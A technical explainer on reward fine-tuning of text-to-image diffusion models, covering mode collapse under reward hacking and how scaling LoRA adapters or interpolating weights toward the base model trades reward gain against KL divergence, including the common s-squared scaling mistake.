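# Scaling LoRA adapters and interpolating weights back toward the base diffusion model after reward fine-tuning

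## Reward fine-tuning of image generators and the reason to undo part of it

Reward fine-tuning trains an image generator further so that its pictures score higher with an automatic judge. The generator has already learned from a very large collection of captioned pictures, and the judge is usually a second neural network that approximates human taste. The score rises easily, but past some point the pictures stop improving with it. Colours turn garish, artefacts appear, and repeated runs of one prompt produce nearly the same picture.

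One remedy needs no further training. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, and anyone who has both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions can multiply that change by a number between zero and one to get a model partway back to its pretrained state. This is called LoRA scaling when the change is stored in a small add-on, the LoRA adapter, and weight interpolation when it is spread across the full set of weights.

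### Sampling, and what an adapter changes

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its trainers have mixed with random noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. Sampling, the making of a new picture, starts from pure noise and uses those predictions to remove it bit by bit. With DDIM, the sampler that Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used for their experiments, each step first estimates the clean picture:

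x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t · ε) / α_t

Here x_t is the current noisy picture, ε is the network's noise prediction, and α_t and σ_t are the proportions of picture and noise at that stage. The step then mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, in the proportions of the next, less noisy stage. Clark and colleagues used fifty steps per picture. They also used classifier-free guidance, a standard method that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. DDIM adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise, which a random seed fixes, determines the picture. Below, diversity mostly means how much the pictures for one prompt differ from seed to seed.

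Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, work in much the same way but predict a different quantity. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the noisy picture is a linear mix of a real picture and noise. The network predicts a velocity, the direction from the picture to the noise, which equals the noise minus the picture. The usual sampling rule, as in *OP-GRPO* (2026), is the Euler step, which multiplies the predicted velocity by a small time step and adds the result to the current state. This repeats until the noise is gone. Both families use the same weights at every step, so a small change to the weights acts dozens of times while the model generates one picture.

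Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to make such a change. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, A and B, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

LoRA keeps a layer's pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to it. Most software also multiplies BA by a constant, alpha over rank. If W₀ has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, it holds a million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for that layer holds 16,000. Clark and colleagues used rank 8 for small experiments and rank 32 for large ones. A LoRA file therefore contains only the difference between the model before and after tuning. If the pretrained model, called the base model, has weights θ₀ and this difference, called the update, is Δ, then the tuned model has weights θ₀ + Δ.

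### Reward models and two ways to train on them

A reward model takes a picture, and usually its prompt, and returns a number. Three reward models recur in this literature, all built on CLIP, a network that turns pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small model on top of CLIP's picture features that rates images from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings. HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) does use the prompt. Annotators chose the better of two images for the same prompt, and the developers tuned a large open version of CLIP to agree with them. PickScore uses the same network, tuned on choices from a web app where users generated pairs of images and rated them.

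Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) note in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that most reward models of this kind reach at best 65–70% accuracy in predicting human choices outside their training data, where random guessing would get 50%. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images in which one had visible artefacts and the other had none. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, and the LAION predictor did so in only 84, which is worse than chance.

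If the reward model is differentiable, the most direct way to train on it is to backpropagate the reward through sampling, as Clark and colleagues do in Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT). DRaFT generates an image, scores it, and applies the chain rule through the reward model and every sampling step to compute how a small change in each weight would have changed the score. It then adjusts the weights to raise the score and repeats with a new prompt and new noise. To save memory, Clark and colleagues train only LoRA weights and store only the input of each sampling step, recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Their variant DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. This takes less computation and also gave better results, apparently because gradients explode over long chains. On the HPSv2 benchmark, the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 0.270, while training through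 all fifty steps gave 0.303 and training through only the last step gave 0.347. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds noise to the finished image a couple of times, denoises it again, and sums the gradients from these copies. It learned about twice as fast as the one-step version and reached 0.354.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need the reward's gradient, so the reward can be anything that returns a number, even the size of the compressed image file. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, treats the sampling steps as a series of decisions. Its sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, so each step is a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts and whose probabilities can be computed exactly. Training generates pictures, scores them, and raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the LAION score more than 200 times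 faster than DDPO. The ordinary sampler for flow models has no randomness after the starting noise, so Liu and colleagues rewrote it as a random process with the same distribution of noisy pictures at every noise level. Their method, Flow-GRPO, generates a group of pictures for each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each picture's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. According to *GARDO* (2025), Flow-GRPO and a related method, DanceGRPO, inspired a line of later work.

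### What goes wrong

The standard small test for these methods, from Black and colleagues, uses 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, with the LAION predictor as the reward. Clark and colleagues ran DRaFT and other methods on it. The pictures improved at first, but as training continued, the outputs became near-copies of one high-scoring kind of picture while the score kept climbing. Black and colleagues had left this overshoot to future work.

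Clark and colleagues report that the models they tuned on HPSv2 alone and on PickScore alone also lost diversity and photographic realism, so training on only forty-five prompts probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. It also happens with reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without any restraint, different seeds gave almost identical pictures. Three years after DDPO, *Explore or Converge?* (2026) shows the same failure on simple animal prompts, along with repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns.

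This is usually called reward hacking, which Hong and colleagues define as the case where optimising an imperfect stand-in makes performance on the real objective worse. In image generators, the trained reward (the score that training maximises) rises while quality, variety or faithfulness to the prompt falls. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, places it late in training, when scores still rise but artefacts and oversaturated colours appear. Faithfulness can also suffer, as when some of Clark and colleagues' tuned models drew detailed pictures even for prompts that specified a simple drawing. But the same training improved results for the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which succeeded almost every time after tuning and less than half the time with the base model.

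A held-out reward, a score not used in training, can detect some of this. In Liu and colleagues' GenEval run without restraint, a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 while accuracy rose to 95%. In their PickScore run, the same measure rose slightly, to 4.16, although the pictures had become nearly identical. Such scores are computed one picture at a time, so a model that produces the same good picture for every seed still scores well.

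### Why the optimum is a single picture

Clark and colleagues saw the collapse as a sign of faults in the reward models. Jena and colleagues disagree. They prove in a lemma that if training only maximises the expected reward, and the model's distribution over pictures can take any shape, then the best distribution for a given prompt puts all its probability on the one picture with the highest reward.

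Expected reward is the average of the rewards of individual pictures, weighted by their probabilities. It cannot exceed the highest reward, and it reaches that value only when all pictures with lower rewards have zero probability. If several pictures tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them gives the same expected reward, so maximizing it does not favor a broad mixture. This holds regardless of the training algorithm or the quality of the reward.

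This also explains why dropout on the reward model didn't help. Clark and colleagues switched off a random share of the model on each use, hoping that a shifting target would be harder to overfit, but the pictures collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95%. Averaged over the random choices, a reward with dropout is still a fixed score for each picture, with its own maximum. They also tried rewarding dissimilarity between pictures in the same batch. The lemma doesn't apply to that reward, because dissimilarity is not a property of any one picture, but in practice it increased variety at the expense of the aesthetic score.

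Jena and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma is limited, because a real model can only produce distributions that its network can generate from noise. A LoRA model is more restricted still, since it allows only low-rank changes to the weights. The single-picture optimum may therefore be out of reach, and the lemma does not show how close training gets to it or how soon. The evidence on those points is empirical. Jena and colleagues tuned SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, on PickScore and generated six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The pose and background varied from seed to seed with the base model but hardly at all with the tuned one.

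I think the two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different symptoms. Even a reward model that scored single images perfectly would drive an unrestricted generator to one image per prompt, so the loss of variety follows from the objective. The quality of that image depends on the reward model.

Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs, warped objects and bodies blended together with every reward they trained on. Their generator, Janus-Pro, builds images piece by piece rather than by denoising, so the finding is evidence more about the rewards than about diffusion. When they added a reward that penalises artefacts, realism improved.

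### Holding the model back, and pulling it back

If maximising reward alone leads to collapse, one remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over pictures drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of how much more likely each picture is under the tuned model than under the base model. It is zero when the two models produce the same distribution, and it grows as the tuned model concentrates on pictures that the base model would rarely make.

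A KL penalty subtracts this quantity, times a coefficient λ, from the reward during training. In the unrestricted setting of the lemma, the optimum then changes from a single picture to the base model's distribution, with each picture's probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and rescaled to sum to one. A large λ keeps the optimum near the base model, and a small one brings it close to collapse. The divergence between finished pictures cannot be computed exactly for a diffusion model, so in practice the penalty is a squared difference between the two networks' predictions during sampling. In Liu and colleagues' PickScore run, the penalty kept the variety and lowered the reward only slightly (23.31 against 23.41 without it, from a base of 21.72), though training took longer. *GARDO* also lists slower convergence and weaker exploration as drawbacks. The trainer has to choose λ beforehand, and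 each value needs its own run.

Early stopping is simpler. The user saves copies of the model during training and keeps one from before the images got worse, accepting a lower trained reward. This needs no extra training, but the user can choose only from models reached during the training run.

The third option keeps the fully tuned model and applies only a fraction of its update:

θ(s) = θ₀ + sΔ

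The scale s is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model, and the models in between form the interpolation path. With a LoRA adapter, the user moves along this path by multiplying the adapter's contribution by s when sampling. Changing s requires no further training, so the user can choose its value after looking at the images.

Scaling down the update is meant to keep more of the improvement than of the overshoot. The lemma does not guarantee this, and because the network is nonlinear, half the update need not produce half the change in the images. Clark and colleagues found that the images changed smoothly from the base model's to the tuned model's as they scaled the update, and in their comparison on a held-out reward, scaling did better than a KL penalty or early stopping. For their largest model, trained on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score, they chose s = 0.75.

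## How to shrink a LoRA adapter or interpolate full weights

Weight interpolation and LoRA scaling are the same operation in two notations. Interpolation averages the two models number by number, with a share s from the tuned model and 1 − s from the base model. Because the tuned weights equal θ₀ + Δ,

(1 − s)θ₀ + sθ_tuned = (1 − s)θ₀ + s(θ₀ + Δ) = θ₀ + sΔ

The θ₀ terms add up to one full copy, and only the update Δ is scaled by s. This holds for any training method if the two models have the same architecture and θ₀ is the exact checkpoint from which training began. If θ₀ came from a different release of the base model, Δ would also include the changes between releases.

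If fine-tuning changed all the weights, the user loads both checkpoints, matches parameters by name, computes (1 − s)θ₀ + sθ_tuned for each one and loads the result into a single network. This form is slightly safer than θ₀ + sΔ because it returns the saved tuned weights exactly at s = 1, while subtracting θ₀ and adding it back can leave small rounding errors.

With a LoRA adapter there is no difference to compute. The trainer has already fixed alpha and the rank, which is the number of columns in B, so the scaled layer uses

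W = W₀ + s · (alpha/rank) · BA

Clark and colleagues likened their LoRA scaling to WiSE-FT, a weight interpolation method that Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022. *Helper methods*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's adapter library PEFT, describes the two as "strictly equivalent" for multipliers between 0 and 1.

Scaling doesn't require another training run. Clark and colleagues' small-scale runs took about 1.5 hours on four Google TPUv4 chips, and their large-scale runs took about 8 hours on sixteen. Sampling from the scaled model takes one model call per step, or two with classifier-free guidance, the same as the base model.

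### Why half strength can become a quarter

The usual mistake comes from taking "multiply the LoRA weights by s" literally. An adapter file holds B and A, not their product, so multiplying everything in the file by s gives

(sB)(sA) = s²BA

An intended 0.5 becomes 0.25, and an intended 0.9 becomes 0.81.

A 2×2 weight matrix with a rank-1 update illustrates this. Let W₀ have 10 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, let B be the column (4, 2) and A the row (1, 2), and let alpha equal the rank, so alpha/rank is 1. The first row of BA is (4×1, 4×2) = (4, 8), and the second is (2×1, 2×2) = (2, 4). In the table, semicolons separate matrix rows.

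| Setting | Added to W₀ | Resulting W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, s = 0 | [0 0; 0 0] | [10 0; 0 10] |
| Tuned model, s = 1 | [4 8; 2 4] | [14 8; 2 14] |
| Correct half strength, s = 0.5 | [2 4; 1 2] | [12 4; 1 12] |
| B and A both halved | [1 2; 0.5 1] | [11 2; 0.5 11] |

The correct half-strength matrix lies midway between the base and tuned ones. Halving both factors turns B from (4, 2) into (2, 1) and A from (1, 2) into (0.5, 1), which moves the matrix only a quarter of the way from base to tuned. Scaling the adapter by s requires multiplying only B, only A, or their product by s, or multiplying both factors by √s.

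The mistake is easy to miss because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so both ends of the path are correct and the images still change smoothly in between. The models in between are also on the correct path, but they are labeled with the wrong values of s. A plot of reward against diversity keeps its shape, though evenly spaced settings bunch up near the base model. The mistake matters when someone reuses a value of s in a different set-up. Clark and colleagues describe multiplying the LoRA parameters by a scalar, which could mean scaling one matrix or both. If they scaled both, their chosen 0.75 corresponds to s = 0.5625 in the notation used here.

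### Setting the scale in software

Most libraries apply alpha over rank automatically, so the user supplies only s. The *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) Guide* for vLLM, a library for serving models, defines the weight change as the requested scale times alpha over rank times BA, and warns against passing a scale that already includes alpha over rank. Its example is an adapter for sampling in fewer steps, with rank 128 and alpha 8, meant to run at a scale of 1.3. The effective strength is 1.3 × 8/128 = 0.08125. If a user passes 0.08125 as the scale, the effective strength drops to about 0.005, a sixteenth of the intended value, and the output is blurred.

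In reward fine-tuning, the stored factor can also be larger than one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned the image model FLUX.2 [dev] with rank 64 and alpha 128, and Ideogram 4 with rank 32 and alpha 64. Both have an alpha/rank factor of 2, so adding s·BA to the weights by hand without that factor gives half the intended update at every s.

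According to Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide for PEFT, the rsLoRA variant divides alpha by the square root of the rank. With rank 64 and alpha 128, that gives a factor of 128/8 = 16, where ordinary LoRA gives 2. PEFT also lets a trainer choose a different rank and alpha for each layer. The safe operation is therefore to multiply each layer's existing factor by s, since overwriting the factors with s would change the balance between layers.

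Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, accepts the scale in several places. Hugging Face's *LoRA* tutorial for that library lists them:

- `set_adapters`, which takes a weight for each loaded adapter;
- the `scale` entry of `cross_attention_kwargs`, passed when generating a picture;
- the `lora_scale` argument of `fuse_lora`, which writes the update into the weights.

The `scale` entry multiplies the weights from `set_adapters`, so entering 0.5 in both places applies a quarter of the update, which is the same s² mistake. PEFT's `rescale_adapter_scale` multiplies the existing scaling factors within a block of code and then restores them.

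Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) claim in *LARA* that the strength of a LoRA update can't be adjusted at sampling time, because an applied or merged update has a fixed size. They propose an adapter for language models that adds a correction of adjustable strength to the activations between layers. The library documentation contradicts their claim about LoRA, which is true only of a merged model whose owner has kept neither the adapter nor the base weights.

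### Applying the update live or fusing it

A library can apply the scaled update while the model runs, computing W₀x and s·(alpha/rank)·B(Ax) separately in each layer and adding them. In a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, a rank-8 adapter adds less than 2% to the number of multiplications. The user can then change s between images without extra computation.

The alternative is to fuse the adapter, which means computing W once for the chosen s, storing it in place of W₀ and discarding the adapter. The fused network runs as fast as the base model. Hugging Face recommends fusing for speed and memory, but the user must pass s when fusing, because the `scale` entry no longer works afterwards. `unfuse_lora` reverses the step only if the user fused a single adapter. If they fused several, they have to reload the model. Hugging Face's *LoRA* reference page for Diffusers 0.38 still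 labels fusing and unfusing as experimental. It makes sense to apply the update live while trying values of s, and to fuse only after settling on one.

Fusing also has a precision problem that gets worse as s shrinks. Image generators often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values lie about 0.4% to 0.8% apart. If the scaled update changes a weight by less than half that gap, rounding removes the change. Applying the adapter live avoids this loss in the weights because the update stays separate from the base weights. vLLM restricts its general merging mode to unquantised weights, meaning weights that have not been compressed to a coarser format. The visible effect on images probably depends on the model, so it is worth comparing a few fused images with live ones before deleting the adapter.

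### Parts of the update that the scale can miss

Scaling the adapter moves the whole model back only if the adapter contains the whole update, which is not always the case.

The text encoder, the separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator, may have its own adapter. Clark and colleagues adapted only the denoising network, after early experiments in which adapting the text encoder or the image decoder brought no improvement. Ban and colleagues also adapted only the denoising network, so neither group's adapters have anything else to scale. Diffusers, however, can load an adapter into both the denoising network and the text encoder. The Hugging Face reference describes the weights in `set_adapters` as weights for the denoising network, while the function that loads a text-encoder adapter has its own scale. If the text encoder's adapter stays at full strength,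 s = 0 restores the base image generator but still gives it prompts encoded by the tuned text encoder.

PEFT can train a layer's biases, the constants it adds to its output, alongside the adapter. Its `modules_to_save` setting also trains and saves whole layers, which could include normalisation layers. Changing the adapter's scale leaves all of these at their tuned values, so the user has to interpolate them separately, as (1 − s) times the base value plus s times the tuned value. Full-weight interpolation covers them automatically because it applies to every parameter.

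Switching off a LoRA adapter doesn't always restore the pretrained model, because some adapters start from a modified base. By default, B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect and the frozen weights are the pretrained ones. Other initialization schemes, such as PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, start with a nonzero adapter and change the frozen weights. LoRA-GA, for example, subtracts a scaled low-rank matrix from each frozen weight matrix, so switching the adapter off leaves the pretrained weights minus that matrix.

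DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) breaks the identity in another way, because its weights are not linear in the update. It uses the adapter to set only the direction of each weight vector and learns the vector's length, m, as a separate number:

w = m · v / ‖v‖, where v = w₀ + (alpha/rank) · (BA)

Here w₀ is one vector of the base matrix, (BA) is the matching vector of the adapter's product, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Multiplying the adapter term by s changes v but not m. If w₀ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and m is 6 after training, then at s = 0 the formula returns (3.6, 4.8), which is 20% longer than the base vector. The weights at intermediate values of s do not lie on the straight line between the base and tuned weights either.

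Interpolating between the original pretrained checkpoint and the full tuned model handles all these cases. The full tuned model is built at s = 1 and includes its biases, its separately trained layers and any modified base weights. This takes more memory than scaling an adapter, but the identity at the start of this section applies without exceptions.

### Testing the set-up with s = 0

At s = 0 the model must reproduce the base model's pictures for the same seed. You can test this by loading the base model from its original file and generating a few pictures with recorded seeds, prompts, guidance and sampler settings, then attaching the adapter, setting s to 0 and generating them again. With a live LoRA the added term is exactly zero, so the pictures should match pixel for pixel, apart from tiny differences if the hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. If the sampler adds noise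 at every step, the seed must fix that noise too.

The reference pictures should come from a freshly loaded base model. In Diffusers, `disable_lora` switches adapters off, but it would leave any tuned biases or altered base weights in place, and these would affect both sets of pictures.

The test can also expose errors in the library. A Diffusers pull request on GitHub includes a log from a run with a requested scale of 0.5. The first denoising step used 0.5 and every later step used 1.0, so most of the picture came from the fully tuned model. The proposed fix was to copy the settings before each call so that the original stayed intact. A single picture from that run might well have passed for half strength, but at s = 0 the mismatch with the base model would have been obvious.

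The check at s = 0 can pass even if alpha is wrong or the software failed to load a layer, because the update is multiplied by zero. According to vLLM's guide, some adapters used to activate even though the software had silently dropped the parts it couldn't match to a layer; current versions raise an error. Comparing pictures made at s = 1 with pictures from the tuned model, made in the software that trained it, catches both problems.

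The s² mistake doesn't affect the weights at s = 0 or s = 1, so you need to check for it at a value in between. For one adapted layer, you can subtract W₀ from the weights at s = 0.5 and at s = 1, then compare the sizes of the two differences (the square root of the sum of squared entries). In the 2×2 example, the full update has size 10, a correct half-strength update has size 5, and the mistaken one has size 2.5.

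## How distance in weights relates to change in the images

The change in the images is not necessarily proportional to the change in the weights. For small updates, the KL divergence from the base model grows approximately with the square of s, the scale applied to the update, so half the update gives about a quarter of the KL. If the reward is also roughly quadratic in the weights and peaks at the full update, half the update keeps about three quarters of the reward gain.

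### Adding up the KL over the sampling steps

The calculation is easiest for a noise-adding sampler like DDPO's, where each step is a draw from a bell curve. Call the centre of the curve, which the network predicts, μ, and its width, which the noise schedule sets, σ_t. The base and tuned models use the same schedule, so at a given noisy picture their bell curves differ only in the centre, and the KL between them is

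KL_t = ‖μ_tuned − μ_base‖² / (2σ_t²)

The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the picture. The KL for the whole run is this sum, averaged over the noisy pictures the tuned model passes through and added up over all the steps.

Suppose a picture is a single number, the sampler takes 50 steps with σ_t = 0.1, and the two centres differ by 0.01 at every step. Each step contributes 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005 to the KL, for a total of 0.25 over the run. If the centres differed by half as much, the total would be 0.0625.

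Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026), in *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, give the same result for a sampler with infinitely many tiny steps. They use Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probability of a random path under two different drifts, a drift being the part of the motion that is not noise:

KL(paths) = average over tuned paths of ½ ∫ ‖(v_tuned − v_base)/σ_t‖² dt

Here v is the drift, which the network's prediction determines. When a noisy sampler is built from a flow model, the drift is the predicted velocity plus a correction for the added noise. The correction also depends on the predicted velocity, so the difference between two models' drifts is the difference between their predicted velocities times a known factor at each noise level.

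This is the KL between whole paths from noise to image. The KL between finished images can't be larger, because the two models can't be easier to tell apart from the end of a path than from the whole path. Jena and colleagues rely on this bound for their KL penalty, but they compute a plain sum of squared differences between noise predictions, without the 1/σ_t² weights. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026), which trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, keeps the weights but averages over positions in the image instead of summing over them as the formula does. KL values from different papers can therefore differ by very large factors for the same change in the model, so ratios within one set-up are safer to interpret.

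### Why the KL falls with the square of the scale

The next step replaces the network by its linear approximation around the base weights. Let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of the prediction with respect to each weight. Then

v(θ₀ + sΔ) − v(θ₀) ≈ s · J_tΔ

The difference in predictions is proportional to s, and the KL contains its square:

KL(s) ≈ ½ s² ΔᵀFΔ

The matrix F is the average of J_tᵀJ_t/σ_t² over the sampling run. It is a version of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in each combination of parameters changes a probability distribution. Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee derive the formula for the full update with σ_t set to 1, and replacing Δ with sΔ adds the factor s².

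At s = 0.5 the predicted KL is 25% of its full-strength value, and at s = 0.75 it is 56%. Halving both LoRA matrices by mistake quarters the weight change, which reduces the predicted KL to a sixteenth of its full-strength value.

The s² dependence does not rely on the details of the sampler. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero at s = 0, where the two models are identical. If it changes smoothly with s, its slope there must be zero, so the first term that can be non-zero is the one in s². The KL between finished pictures is therefore also quadratic at small s, with the same or a smaller coefficient.

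The approximation depends on the update being small. Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee assume that the fine-tuned model stays close to the base model throughout LoRA training. This is plausible for a mild adapter, but doubtful for a reward-tuned model that produces nearly the same image for every seed. The formula should therefore predict the ratio between s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 better than the ratio between s = 0.5 and s = 1.

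### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Two updates of the same length in weight space can change a model's output by very different amounts. *Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training image classifiers, illustrates this with a bell curve that has centre μ and variance 1 + 0.001σ. Changing the parameter σ from 10 to 20 moves the parameters a distance of 10 but raises the variance only from 1.01 to 1.02, and the KL divergence between the two curves is below 0.0001. Changing μ by 10 moves the parameters the same distance and gives a KL divergence of about 50.

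Some LoRA updates barely affect the model's predictions, and others change them at every noise level. Two adapters of the same length and rank can therefore have very different values of ΔᵀFΔ, so knowing a scale that suits one doesn't help much in choosing a scale for the other.

In a related experiment on video models, *DART* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attached six adapters made for a 40-step image-to-video model to a version that its developers had compressed to four steps. A summary of how well the weight structures of the two models lined up was almost identical for all six adapters, between 0.00264 and 0.00265. Yet their scores ranged from −1.27 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 means that an adapter kept its whole effect and 0 means that it lost it. These adapters changed appearance or motion, not reward, and the summary does not measure the length of the update, but the result is direct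 evidence that similar numbers in weight space can go with different outputs. Li and colleagues conclude that an adapter should be measured by the change it causes in the network's predictions, which is also what F measures.

### Samplers that add no noise

The path KL stops being a useful measure with DDIM or the Euler method, which add no noise after the start. In the one-number example, reducing σ_t from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the KL from 0.25 to 25, and it grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. With no noise, each starting point leads to exactly one path, so if the two models' paths differ, one path is enough to tell which model produced it, and the KL is infinite however small the difference is.

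Girsanov's theorem needs a noise term, so it doesn't apply to deterministic sampling. *Robustness and Structure Preservation in Flow-Based Generative Models via Wasserstein Path-Space Divergences* (2024) makes this point about flow matching. An error bound in *Pathway to O(√d) Complexity bound under Wasserstein metric of flow-based models* (2025) multiplies the drift error by 1/(2ε), where ε is the amount of noise, so the bound grows without limit as the noise goes to zero.

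The finished pictures are still random because the starting noise is random, so the KL between the two models' pictures can be finite even when the path KL is not. Computing this KL requires tracking how much the sampler squeezes or stretches the space around each picture, along the whole path. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, consider this too much computation for training.

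Fan and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance instead of KL. It is the square root of the average squared distance between images from the two models, when the images are paired to make that average as small as possible. It stays finite in cases where KL may be infinite, such as when the two models' images lie on thin surfaces that do not overlap. Fan and colleagues derive an upper bound that takes little enough compute to use as a training penalty.

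We can also bound the distance after training by generating pictures from the base model and the scaled model with the same seeds, then averaging the squared distance between pictures that share a seed. This is an upper bound because the best pairing can't give a larger average than pairing by seed. For small s, each picture moves by an amount roughly proportional to s, so the average squared distance is again roughly proportional to s². Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee prove a bound of this form for a model whose predictions are a weighted average of two other models' predictions. Its constant grows exponentially with how sharply the velocity varies between neighbouring pictures, so their bound is probably of little use for estimating the size of the distance.

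Another option is to measure the squared velocity difference without dividing by σ_t². *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the KL between finished pictures that shows what this measure omits. The bound is half the integrated squared velocity difference, plus a term that depends on the paths, minus the integrated divergence of the velocity difference. The divergence is the rate at which the difference pushes neighbouring pictures apart, and it is negative when the difference pulls them together. The method uses only the first term as its training objective, and the paper infers from the good results that the divergence term was small.

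That inference is less safe for reward hacking, because a loss of variety pulls neighbouring pictures together. Suppose each picture is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. A constant velocity difference shifts the whole distribution, and the KL is exactly half the integrated squared difference. A velocity difference that pulls every number slightly toward zero, with the same average square, gives about twice that KL. So the squared velocity difference can understate the change in a model that has started to collapse.

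### How much of the reward gain survives

To find out what scaling costs in reward, we need an approximation for the reward too. Suppose that the average reward is a quadratic function of the weights, with its maximum at the tuned weights. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the negative reward, which describes how steeply the reward falls off in each direction. Then the reward lost at scale s, compared with the tuned model, is

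lost(s) = ½ (1 − s)² ΔᵀHΔ

At s = 0 this is the whole gain from fine-tuning. The share of the gain that remains is therefore

1 − (1 − s)² = 2s − s²

| s | Share of reward gain kept | Share of full KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The reward is flat near its maximum at s = 1, where the KL is steepest, so the first step back loses very little reward. Going from 1 to 0.9 loses 1% of the gain and removes 19% of the KL. Similarly, the first tenth of the update brings 19% of the gain and only 1% of the KL. This is the best simple argument for scaling, and it requires only that both curves are quadratic, with no information about F or H.

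Clark and colleagues chose a scale of 0.75, which in the table corresponds to 94% of the gain at 56% of the KL. If they multiplied both LoRA matrices by 0.75, the effective scale was 0.5625, which corresponds to 81% of the gain at 32% of the KL.

The gain in this calculation is in the trained reward. How a held-out reward changes along the path has to be measured separately.

### Scaling as the solution of a penalised problem

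Jena and colleagues offer a related justification. Their Lemma 2 states that, if the tuned weights minimise some function f (here the negative reward) and f is convex near them, then the scaled weights θ₀ + sΔ minimise f plus a penalty on the distance from the base weights. The proof replaces f by its quadratic approximation around the tuned weights and adds the penalty

p · (θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀)

with p as the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

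H(θ − θ_tuned) + pH(θ − θ₀) = 0

H appears in both terms, so it cancels, and the solution is θ = θ₀ + Δ/(1 + p), which means s = 1/(1 + p). A penalty of strength 1 corresponds to s = 0.5, and a penalty of strength 1/3 to s = 0.75.

The approximation to f can be pictured as a bowl with its lowest point at the tuned weights. The penalty is the same bowl scaled by p, with its lowest point at the base weights. Because the bowls have the same shape, the lowest point of their sum lies on the straight line between the base and tuned weights, and its position on that line depends only on p.

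The algebra is correct given its assumptions, so the lemma is only as good as they are.

The 75% figure assumes that training has converged, so that the tuned weights are a true minimum of the loss. Trainers may stop a run while the reward is still rising. If the reward is quadratic in s and peaks at s = 2, and training stopped halfway there, s = 0.5 keeps 58% of the gain. If the reward rises in a straight line, s = 0.5 keeps 50%.

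Even after convergence, LoRA can also violate the proof's assumption that the reward has zero slope in every direction. Training can rescale B, so at a LoRA optimum the reward has zero slope along the interpolation path, which is enough for the 2s − s² result. But the reward can still have a slope in directions that a low-rank adapter cannot reach, so the scaled model is not guaranteed to solve the penalised problem over all weights.

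The quadratic approximation also has to hold across the full update, because the lemma assumes convexity near the tuned weights but the solution for small s lies near the base weights. The approximation would fail if, for example, the reward barely moved until s = 0.4 and then rose quickly. Measuring the trained reward at s = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would test this. Under the quadratic, the four successive steps bring 44%, 31%, 19% and 6% of the gain. Shrinking steps are consistent with the assumption, while a step larger than the one before it contradicts convexity.

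I think the third assumption, which concerns the penalty, is the weakest. The lemma describes a Tikhonov, or L2, penalty, which penalizes movement equally in every direction. The proof uses H instead, which penalizes movement only in directions where the reward changes. With an actual L2 penalty, H no longer cancels, so each direction shrinks by its own factor. The result then stays on the interpolation path only if the reward's curvature is the same in every direction the update uses.

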